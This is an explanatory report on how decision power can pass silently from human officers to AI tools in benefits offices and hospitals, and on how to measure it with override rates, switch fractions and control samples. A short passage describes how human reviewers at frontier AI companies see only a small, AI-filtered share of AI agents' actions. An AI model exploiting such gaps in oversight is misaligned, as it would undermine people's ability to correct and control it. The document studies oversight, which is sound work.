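# Should human and AI decision-makers be kept separate or work together?

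## What it means for decision power to move to an AI unnoticed

Organisations that use AI to help make decisions, including hospitals, welfare offices, factories and AI companies, usually leave a person formally in charge. Even when that person signs off on each decision, the AI's advice can come to determine the result without anyone deciding that it should. Organisations can guard against this in two broad ways. Under separation, people and AI form their judgements independently, with separate information, records or reporting lines. Under collaboration, a person and an AI work on the same decision and see each other's contributions as they make it. The approach that keeps decisions with people depends on how power moves to the AI.

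Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provides an ordinary example. It runs Employment and Support Allowance, the main benefit for people whose health limits their work. According to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, a tool matches the condition a claimant enters to the closest entry on a central list, then passes the match to an automated step that registers the claim. An agent then reviews the case and makes the final decision. The tool has processed over 780,000 cases since July 2020 and saved 42,500 staff hours, or a little over three minutes a case.

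The agent holds formal authority, the recognised right to make or sign the decision. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, regardless of who signs. An agent who reads the medical evidence and would correct a bad match has both. If she only glances at the code and moves on, the tool has real authority over that part of the case and she has only formal authority. A silent transfer occurs when real authority passes from people to an AI without anyone authorising it, while formal authority stays where it was.

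The DWP's risk assessment considers whether the tool might make the agent's decision less meaningful, and its remedy is to train staff to check each result. But the reason to check has changed as the tool has improved. Until 2024 it compared spellings and got 35 per cent of matches right. An agent who accepted every match without checking would have been wrong about two times in three, and would soon have noticed. The current version gets 87 per cent right, so the same agent would now be wrong about once in eight.

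### Aghion and Tirole's model

Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that a boss who can overrule a subordinate often lets the subordinate's decision stand because the subordinate is better informed.

In its simplest form, the model has a supervisor and a proposer. They face several projects that look identical until somebody studies them, and at least one is so bad that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing. The supervisor learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The proposer learns the same with probability e. An informed supervisor picks the project she likes best. An uninformed supervisor accepts the proposal because their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing, and because she fears picking something worse herself. The proposer's real authority is the probability that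 his choice prevails, which is (1 − E)e because he must be informed when she is not.

If E is 0.2 and e is 0.95, the proposer's real authority is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Out of 100 cases, the supervisor decides 20 on her own knowledge, and 4 do not go ahead because neither of them knows anything. The proposer decides the other 76, even though the supervisor keeps her full right to overrule him.

Now give her more work. If she supervises m identical streams of cases, she raises her effort on each until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

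(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)

Here B is her gain when her own favourite goes ahead, and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the proposer's favourite. The right side, g′, is the burden of one more unit of effort, which rises with mE, her total effort across all cases. If e is fixed, the left side does not depend on m, so mE must stay constant as m grows, and E falls in inverse proportion to m. Doubling the caseload lowers E from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the proposer's real authority from 0.76 to about 0.86. Doubling it again raises that authority to 0.90.

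Aghion and Tirole let e vary, because a human subordinate who expects less interference has more reason to investigate. They conclude that a firm benefits from keeping its managers somewhat overloaded. There is no obvious reason why software would study a claim more thoroughly because the officer is busy. When an AI makes the proposals, the supervisor therefore loses control without gaining extra initiative from the subordinate.

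FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* describes a caseload of this kind at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. At a congressional hearing, an official testified that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation". The department had 600,000 claims pending, and the subcommittee's senior Democrat said it had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. The official was describing formal authority, while the staffing figures are relevant to E.

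Michigan's health department told state senators that an AI tool had read 17,500 food-benefit cases in three months, more than a person or team could read in a year, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). If so, no such team can reread them all. States have a strong motive to keep using these tools because those with payment error rates above 6 per cent must start to cover part of the programme's cost, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10 per cent. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems to catch payment errors.

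The left side of the equation also matters. If we treat the DWP's matching tool as a proposer that always proposes something (e = 1), and let α be the share of matches it gets right, then the agent's gain from looking for herself fell by four-fifths, from 0.65B to 0.13B, when that share rose from 35 to 87 per cent. The model fits only roughly, because a human proposer in it can admit ignorance and a closest-match tool cannot. Still, it shows that agents can start checking less just because the tool gets better, without becoming lazier. In a version of the model where investigation delays the project, the supervisor also looks less carefully the less time she has.

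### Three routes

**The AI selects the evidence and the options.** The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a commentary by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes a recruiter given an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer given a risk score, and a procurement director given a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes a real choice, but from options that someone or something else selected. A worker quoted in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which compares workplaces where AI assists, decides or directs, said, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point."

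An AI can select cases before an officer sees them. The DWP is testing a model that picks which Universal Credit claims to review for incorrect payments. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that staff will always decide the selected cases, but staff can't decide anything about a claim the model passes over. Being picked also has consequences for claimants who were paid correctly, and according to a research group cited in the article, only 21 per cent of reviews turn up a payment error.

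Diligence gives little protection against this route. In the model, the supervisor gains knowledge through effort. But if everything she reads comes from the proposer, she learns very little by reading more. The Veterans Affairs inspector general found 8,000 automated decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and had incomplete evidence summaries, according to FedScoop. An examiner could study such a summary carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

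Some of the power goes to the people who design and configure the AI agent. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that they gain actual control over decisions without the formal right to make them. The agent can easily seem neutral because, as the paper points out, it has no interest of its own in gathering authority.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how far a buyer can steer an AI model it has bought. One comparison gave 20 either-or decision scenarios to Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor fine-tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The aligned version was much less able to reverse its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. Park also calculates how far a model must shift for a reversal. If it favours one option 90 per cent of the time, bringing it to even odds takes a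 shift of at least 0.51 nats (a unit of distance between probability distributions). At 99 per cent, it takes at least 1.61. If a vendor permits a smaller shift than the reversal needs, it has in effect removed the other option, whatever the buyer writes in the prompt. Park's evidence for closed commercial models is indirect, because outsiders cannot see the versions that existed before alignment training.

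Selection is not bad in itself. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns of supervised systems in which the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default, but it also acknowledges that AI advice can show people options they would never have considered.

**The reviewer stops checking.** Here the evidence is available and the person no longer looks at it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes one way this could happen: a system asks for approval so often that the overseer starts approving by rule of thumb. (Psychologists study this decline in monitoring as automation complacency.)

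Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) show in *LLMs in social services* that a chatbot's wrong suggestions can mislead people who know their work. They gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions on food-benefit rules. A control group answered alone and got 49 per cent right. The rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong. On easy questions, the ones the control group answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many of the caseworkers who got these questions wrong would presumably have answered correctly without the suggestion.

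The same caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions where the suggestions were always correct, they scored 65 per cent, when following the suggestions would have given them 100. So the experiment does not show that people always defer to the machine. It was also a written test, taken by advisers who help people apply but do not decide claims. More than a third of them failed an attention check.

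In the field study *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An AI can therefore gain real authority over only some of an office's cases.

**The reviewer loses the skill to check.** An officer who has accepted matches for five years may no longer recognise an exception, and her junior colleague may never have learned to. In the model, this makes becoming informed harder, so E stays low even if the caseload shrinks. The evidence for this is thinner. World Economic Forum commentary raises the worry about juniors only as a question. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that systems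 that give direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on them were then worse at spotting even obvious errors. The cause could be lost skill or only lost vigilance.

The right remedy depends on how decision power moved to the AI. More time per case helps an officer who has stopped checking, but it does little about a selective file. An officer who never learned to judge a claim unaided needs training first.

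### When the shift is not silent

When an organisation delegates, it deliberately and explicitly gives a person or an AI authority over defined cases. If the DWP published a rule that exact matches need no review, the tool would settle those matches openly, and a claimant with a complaint would know which rule to challenge. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that adjusts the AI's authority as evidence about its performance accumulates. Authority might change considerably under such a policy, but someone chose the rule that governs the change. Aghion and Tirole describe a milder case, in which a superior has the power and knowledge to overrule her subordinates but holds back on minor matters to preserve their initiative. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping.

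Agencies cannot always openly delegate decisions to an AI. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes US rules that require civil servants to make benefits determinations, and other rules that require agencies to outsource their technology. States cannot tell how much an AI may lawfully do. That uncertainty gives an agency some reason to keep an officer signing decisions without examining closely whether the officer or the AI is making them.

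Sometimes the shift of decision power to an AI is only partly noticed. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that machine outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules without the system holding any office. Suppose a manager requires officers to give written reasons whenever they depart from a risk score, but not when they agree with it. Somebody authorised that rule, but probably nobody meant it to lead tired officers to accept the score just to avoid writing reasons.

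A silent transfer is harder to distinguish from justified reliance on a tool. An officer might check every match for a year, find few errors, and then look closely only at the unusual matches and a sample of the rest, as people do with a good colleague's work. She keeps real authority as long as her reliance depends on evidence. If the next version of the tool slipped back towards 35 per cent, she would notice and go back to checking. An officer who has stopped checking the sample works in the same way on most days, but she would not notice the decline. If her department still tells claimants that an agent decides, that is a silent transfer, however good the tool is.

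Measuring only how much people hand over to an AI will therefore not distinguish these cases. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes logging how much a person hands over, what checking she does afterwards, and whether she takes control back. Someone who hands over a great deal but takes control back in time may be exercising better oversight than someone who hands over a little and never checks it.

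### The range of arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person has seen when she first judges | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case | No AI answer exists |
| Concurrent advice | The case together with the AI's answer | The same person |
| Human-first | The case; the AI's answer follows once she has recorded a judgement | The same person, who may revise |
| Separate judgements with an arbiter | The case only | A third party |
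| AI alone | No person judges the case | Nobody, unless someone appeals |

Practitioners more often speak of a human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses these terms and notes that in-the-loop oversight is the strongest and slowest of the three, and that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. The labels leave out whether the person saw the AI's answer before forming her own. She is in the loop under both concurrent advice and human-first, but only human-first has her reach her own view first, so that she can compare it with the AI's.

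Decisions made without AI can still be bad. According to Ho and colleagues, nearly half of US food-assistance denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice. Even without AI, the person who signs a decision may not be the one who made it. Aghion and Tirole built their model on boards and executives who rubber-stamp other people's decisions.

Concurrent advice is the simplest form of collaboration. Decision power can still move to the AI by all three routes, but the advice can also help a great deal. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers who saw suggestions scored 21 percentage points higher on average than those who did not. In a human-first design, the person and the AI start separately and collaborate afterwards. With an arbiter, the two judgements stay separate until a third person compares them. This takes up that person's time, and they can become overloaded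 too.

In an extreme case, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system between 2013 and 2015 that sent fraud accusations automatically. It accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93 per cent of the time, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite. Handing a decision entirely to a machine closes the gap between formal and real authority, but it does not make the decisions any better.

### What makes a separation institutional

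Suppose a benefits office names one of its officers "independent reviewer" and changes nothing else. She sits at the same screen, reads the same AI summary and works to the same daily target. Her E is what it was before. For the separation to be institutional, several things have to differ:

- **People.** Whoever judges the claim has not already seen the AI's answer to it.
- **Information.** She works from the claimant's own documents, and no AI has summarised or filtered them for her.
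- **Records.** She enters her finding before anyone compares it with the AI's, and the entry stays as she wrote it.
- **Reporting lines.** Her manager does not answer for the tool's success or for the speed of the queue.

Information is the easiest of these to lose. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes human reviewers at leading AI developers who see a small part of what the companies' AI agents do, usually after other AI systems have reviewed it first. The reviewers are organisationally separate from the agents, but AI still chooses most of what they see.

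A role's title also leaves its powers undefined. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, note that a participant called the "critic" in a research system may find a fault but have no authority to stop the work. They count an approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) likewise calls for overseers of AI in public benefits to have actual power to intercede. The personnel system must not undermine that power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding should not harm a person's career under a throughput metric. An officer appraised on cases closed per day is penalized every time she reopens one.

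Adding reviewers can weaken oversight, a problem Aghion and Tirole analyzed in firms with several owners. When equal partners split the returns, each has less reason to investigate, because another partner may do it. If the burden of effort grows at a plausible rate (they use a quadratic), the partners as a group know less than a single owner would, and the subordinate's real authority grows. Adding partners improves monitoring only if that burden rises very steeply. Two officers who both sign the same claim, each trusting that the other has read it, are in much the same position.

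## How to measure who is really deciding

Most organisations that use AI advice already hold two facts about each case: what the AI recommended and what the officer finally decided. From these they can work out an agreement rate, or the override rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that the officer rejects. Both figures cost almost nothing to produce, but neither can show on its own that power has moved. An officer who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer herself, or she may have given up her own answer for the AI's. To tell these apart, we need to know what she would have decided alone, and an ordinary case file doesn't contain that. (A review rate, such as the share of an AI agent's actions that staff at an AI company look at, has the same gap.)

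### The same agreement rate, different deciders

Suppose officers decide 1,000 yes-or-no claims with an AI's advice, and their final decisions match the AI's in 970. The agreement rate is 97 per cent and the override rate is 3 per cent. The number of decisions the AI changed depends on how often the officers would have disagreed with it if they had worked alone.

| Claims on which officers alone would have disagreed | Claims that moved to the AI's answer | Switch fraction |
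|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 500 | 470 | 94% |

The switch fraction is the share of cases that end as the AI proposed, among cases where the person's own judgement differs from the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's overconfidence affects their use of AI advice, measures it alongside the agreement rate. If officers would have disagreed with the AI on 200 claims and still disagree on only 30, at least 170 must have moved to the AI's answer. The true number could be higher, because officers sometimes drop an answer they shared with the AI. For each claim where that happens, one more must have moved to the AI's answer to leave only 30 disagreements. The table assumes that officers never drop a shared answer.

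Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance on an AI as the corresponding probability:

γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>]

Here a is the final decision, y<sup>AI</sup> is the AI's recommendation, and y<sup>H</sup> is what the person would have recommended before seeing it. γ is undefined when the two recommendations match, because nobody can then tell which one the person followed.

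The number of disputed cases matters as well as the switch fraction. At 85 per cent, the AI settled 170 claims if officers would have disputed 200, but only 34 if they would have disputed 40.

Even a high switch fraction doesn't prove a silent transfer. An officer may overlook a doctor's letter, read it after seeing that the AI cited it, and change her mind, but she is still the one deciding. Her colleague may switch just because the AI's answer differs from his. The switch fraction counts both cases the same way, so we also need to know whether people switch more readily when the AI is right.

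### When the answer is a number

Some decisions are amounts, such as how much a claimant was overpaid, and a person can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If an officer first puts the overpayment at £400, the AI puts it at £600 and she settles on £550, she has moved £150 of the £200 towards the AI's figure, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own figure, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), research on AI advice took its basic set-up from research on human advice. A "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

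The formula is unreliable when the officer's first figure is close to the AI's. If the AI had said £402 and the officer had ended at £410 because she found another payslip, the weight would be 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, therefore leaves out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. On that measure, participants gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. Fitting a single weight to the pooled forecasts from the same kind of round gave 0.55 for both. An office that wants to compare one year with the next should therefore choose its method first.

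An average weight can also mislead. A figure of 0.5 could mean that every officer moved halfway toward the AI's recommendation, or that half of them copied it and the other half ignored it. In the second case, the AI makes half the decisions.

### Can the officer tell good advice from bad?

Suppose the AI is right on 160 of the 200 disputed claims and the officers' own answers are right on the other 40. Two offices each switch on 170 claims, but not the same 170.

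| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched where the AI was right (160 claims) | 150 | 130 |
| Switched where the AI was wrong (40 claims) | 20 | 40 |
| Kept a correct answer against the AI | 20 | 0 |
| Kept a wrong answer against the AI | 10 | 30 |
| Disputed claims decided correctly | 170 | 130 |

The two offices have identical agreement rates, override rates and switch fractions, but Office B's staff never override the AI when it is wrong. They would have made more correct decisions, 160 in total, by copying it every time.

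*Knowing About Knowing* uses two measures that would show the difference. The first is how often a person who starts wrong switches when the AI is right, which is 94 per cent of the time in Office A and 81 per cent in Office B. The second is how often a person who starts right keeps her answer when the AI is wrong, which is 50 per cent of the time in Office A and never in Office B.

Guo and colleagues split the lost decisions by cause. If the files contain enough to show who is right, an officer who had to switch on exactly 170 claims could get at most 190 right, by switching on all 160 where the AI was right and on 10 where it wasn't. They call the 10 claims she loses by switching too often "reliance loss". The rest is "discrimination loss", which comes from switching on the wrong claims and amounts to 20 claims in Office A and 60 in Office B. (They express both losses as fractions of the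 most that combining the two judgements could gain, here 40 claims.) The two causes call for different remedies. Staff who misjudge the AI's accuracy may only need to be told what it is, whereas staff who know it and still pick badly may need better incentives or a clearer display of the evidence.

An office can measure one version of this without knowing anyone's first answer, by calculating separate override rates for the AI's correct and wrong recommendations. Suppose the AI and the officers gave the same wrong answer on 20 of the other 800 claims, making the AI wrong on 60 in all. Office A overrode 20 of those 60 recommendations, or 33 per cent, and about 1 per cent of the correct ones. Office B overrode none of the wrong ones and about 3 per cent of the correct ones. Staff who check the AI's work should override its mistakes far more often than its correct answers.

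It is hard to find out who was right. Someone has to pay a second expert to redo the case or wait for later events to reveal the answer, which happens more readily in some cases than others. Claimants may appeal if the office wrongly refuses them, but they have no reason to complain if it wrongly pays them. A low catch rate also doesn't show how much the AI influenced officers, because they might have missed the same errors without its advice.

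### Recovering the missing judgement

If officers record their own answer before they see the AI's, the office will know for every case what they would have decided without it. Other offices can use a control sample to estimate how often officers would agree with the AI without seeing its answer. They pick some claims at random, hide the AI's answer from the officer, and afterwards compare the officer's decision with the AI's.

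Suppose an office does this with 100 claims and finds 20 disagreements. Allowing for chance, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 13 and 29 per cent. If officers who see the advice override it 3 per cent of the time, the switch fraction is then between 77 and 90 per cent (again assuming no moves away from the AI). So a fairly small sample can reveal a large transfer. But if the officers disagree on only 4 of the 100 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 per cent, and the switch fraction anywhere from zero to about 70 per cent. An office where people and the AI mostly agree therefore needs a much larger sample.

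Control samples take staff time, and officers have to work from the full file without the AI's summary. They also go without advice that may be good, as it was on average in the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, so a claimant in the sample might well get a worse decision.

A control sample can miss a gradual transfer. An officer who has picked up the tool's habits, or lost some of her own skill, will disagree with it less often even when she can't see its answer, so the switch fraction will understate the tool's influence. A sample from before the tool was introduced gives a better baseline, as long as the claims haven't changed much since.

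An organisation can test whether reviewers still check recommendations by inserting deliberately wrong ones, called seeded errors, and seeing whether reviewers catch them. A supervisor might take a closed claim with a known answer, attach a false recommendation and put it in the normal queue. If she uses a live claim instead, she must stop any wrong decision before it reaches anyone.

Seeding errors avoids the long wait to learn who was right, because the supervisor knows from the start. But each seeded error takes up a reviewer's time, and a small number gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. More seeds would narrow the range, but they would also make errors more common than normal, and staff who notice may check harder than usual. Many will also resent it if they think their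 employer is trying to trick them.

The bigger weakness is that supervisors can only plant errors they have thought of. A reviewer might catch every mismatched date of birth and still accept a plausible misreading of a medical report. Planting errors in the queue also doesn't test how the AI selects cases for review. And when a reviewer misses a planted error, supervisors can't tell from the miss alone whether the reviewer had stopped looking or didn't know the rule. It helps to give the same claims to colleagues without the false recommendation. If the colleagues mostly decide correctly, the recommendation probably misled the reviewer.

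### Radiologists and blood clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, January 2026) examines 117,063 chest scans that 389 radiologists signed off at a large academic health system. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI tool site by site between August 2019 and July 2022, and a little under half the scans come from before it arrived. When the tool finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious area.

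Once the tool was in use, radiologists agreed with it on 96.7 per cent of scans, almost exactly the rate in the worked example. But the AI flagged a clot on only 10.7 per cent of scans, so a radiologist who never diagnosed one would still have agreed with it 89 per cent of the time. The flagged scans are more informative. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12 per cent in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases throughout.

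Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from patient outcomes that the AI's positive findings were usually correct. Or they may have developed automation bias, which means following a wrong automated recommendation or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The researchers add that hospitals may have encouraged radiologists to side with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

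Their data can't settle this, because they have the AI's prediction and the final report but no record of what the radiologist would have concluded alone. Part of that record might be recoverable. The vendor supplied predictions only for scans from after the tool went live. If it ran the same software on the roughly 54,000 earlier scans, researchers could compare those predictions with the existing reports to see how often radiologists disagreed with the AI when they couldn't see its answer. Comparing that rate with the rate after the tool went live would need some adjustment, because emergency patients made up 56 per cent of scans before the AI and 75 per cent after.

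To separate learning from automation bias, researchers would also need to know which of the AI's flags were false. A panel of experts could check by rereading a sample of each year's flagged scans without seeing the AI's answer or the original report. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 scans a year and 100 of the flags are false. In the first year radiologists reject 300, so at least 200 of their rejections are mistakes. In the second year they reject 120. If those include nearly all the false flags, the radiologists have learned when to trust the AI. If they include only 30, the radiologists are now accepting 70 false findings, and patients may be getting blood thinners they don't need. It would also help to know which radiologists found out what later happened to their patients, since the others couldn't have learned from those outcomes.

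Accuracy figures from other studies are a poor substitute for data on the tool in use. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled results in which such tools detect 88 per cent of clots and correctly clear 86 per cent of scans without one. If clots were as common as these radiologists' diagnoses suggest, a tool with that accuracy would flag about 22 per cent of scans, twice as many as this one did.

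Follow-up scans offer limited evidence about who was right. Only 3.8 per cent of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the AI had flagged the first scan and the radiologist had cleared it, both found no clot on 65 per cent of second scans and both found one on 31 per cent. The radiologist may have missed some of those clots the first time, but others could have formed between scans. The patients who had a second scan were also presumably the ones whose doctors were still worried.

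The same study shows that people can reach the same override rate in different ways. The researchers tracked how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the AI's positive alerts. The quarter who hovered least (on 8 per cent of alerts) and the quarter who hovered most (on 45 per cent) each rejected about 19 per cent of positive findings. Radiologists in between, who hovered on about a quarter of alerts, rejected only 9 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hovered least skipped the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to doubt it. Hovering is a crude sign of attention, but the override rate alone would not have distinguished these two groups.

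Figures for individual radiologists also need care, because each radiologist sees few flags. A typical radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, which works out at about seven flags a year. Someone who rejected 12 per cent of flags would have roughly a four in ten chance of rejecting none in a given year. So the fall in the median radiologist's rejection rate for positive findings, from around 20 per cent to zero, doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists stopped questioning the AI. The rejection rate of the most sceptical radiologists (the 95th percentile) fell from 65 per cent to 30 per cent by the second year, then rose to about 50 per cent by the fifth. The researchers think some may have deferred too much and then corrected themselves.

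Death rates among patients stayed roughly the same after hospitals introduced the AI. That is reassuring about safety, but it doesn't show who is deciding, because an accurate AI could take over many diagnoses without raising the death rate. Hospitals started using the tool at different times, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate its effects by comparing hospitals that have it with those still waiting for it. However, three-quarters of the scans come from three large sites that all started within about a month of each other.

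### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Counsellors at Poland's job centres very rarely overrode a computer system's decisions, but there was still a good deal of hidden human influence. From 2014 the system sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It used a fixed scoring formula, so it was much simpler than most of what people now call AI. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. The counsellor who interviewed each person could change the result.

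Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of them had done so at least once, according to a 2015 labour ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, gives a similar early figure of just under 1 in 100.

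Changing a profile took effort and carried some risk. The counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry might later inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time to think. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted four minutes at most, or about 15 seconds for each question they had to ask. Niklas likewise reports that staff lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

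Counsellors did not necessarily trust the system. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found staff who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. *How Context Matters*, a preprint on the same system, argues that earlier research on human oversight focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It groups the influences on frontline staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An office that looked only at the 0.58 per cent figure might train staff on the dangers of trusting computers, when they needed more time and a safer way to object.

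The low rate also hid decisions the counsellors made. The software filled in 8 of the 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor chose the other 16 from fixed lists that the unemployed person couldn't see. One question was about obstacles to finding work, and none of its 22 options covered homelessness. Some counsellors ticked whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who picks answers to get the profile she wants doesn't need to override the software, so the system logs her as agreeing with it.

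In the worked example, a 3 per cent override rate could hide 170 decisions that had moved to the AI. Here, people were still making some of the decisions where they appeared to agree with the AI, though nobody had authorised them to decide in that way either. To measure how much counsellors influence the profiles, a job centre could record some interviews, with permission, and have two counsellors enter the answers separately. If they often produced different profiles for the same person, much of the result would depend on the counsellor.

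The ministry also had power over the results. It controlled the questions and the scores, and it refused to disclose the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. Comparing counsellors with the software would miss this influence, because the ministry's choices were built into the software.

It would have been hard in Poland to split the overrides by whether the computer was right, because there was no agreed way to establish a person's correct profile, and unemployed people had no formal right to appeal against theirs. The ministry could still have collected an unaided sample by having counsellors choose a profile for some people before the computer calculated one, then counting how often the two differed.

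## Why reviewers stop checking and lose the skill to check

Hiding the AI's answer or planting an error can show that officers have stopped checking, but an office needs to know why they stopped to choose a remedy. Psychologists studied this problem in simulated cockpits long before today's AI. They distinguish automation complacency, which is monitoring a system less because it is usually right, from automation bias, which is making mistakes by relying on it. A complacent officer can go months without making a mistake if the system makes none.

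### Early experiments in flight simulators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those the participants caught. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine's reliability varied.

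When monitoring was their only task, participants caught malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. They missed malfunctions when they also had to steer and manage fuel, which is closer to the position of an officer with a full queue.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had eighty students fly eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, and the other half had no aid. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

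On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for people without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and people followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions. One participant followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

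These students guessed that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were right, when 94 per cent were. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring, made more errors of both kinds. Skitka asked about these beliefs after the flights, so their answers may partly reflect how they had behaved.

In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people with an automated aid did better than people without it when the aid worked, and worse when it failed. On the 88 events where it worked properly, people with the aid responded correctly to 83 and people without it to 72. On the 12 where it failed, people with the aid got fewer than 6 right and people without it got nearly all 12. The paper's summary is that people without automation outperformed those who had it, but this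 is true only of the events where the aid failed. Overall, the aid gained people about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. If it had failed on more than about a fifth of events, and people had behaved in the same way, they would have done better without it.

### When it makes sense to stop checking

Skitka's students got better results with the aid while giving up some of their control to it. An office can end up in the same position even if everyone in it behaves sensibly. Checking an AI's recommendation is worthwhile when:

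error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong decision does £1,000 of harm, checking an AI's decision costs £10 of an officer's time, and an officer who checks catches 80 per cent of errors. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the average check prevents £40 of harm (0.05 × 0.8 × £1,000), so checking is worthwhile. If a new version cuts the error rate to 0.5 per cent, the average check prevents £4 of harm but still costs £10. With these figures, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate drops below 1.25 per cent.

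| Per 1,000 cases | Old version, all checked | New version, all checked | New version, none checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the AI | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors that reach claimants | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Harm from those errors | £10,000 | £1,000 | £5,000 |
| Cost of checking | £10,000 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Total cost | £20,000 | £11,000 | £5,000 |

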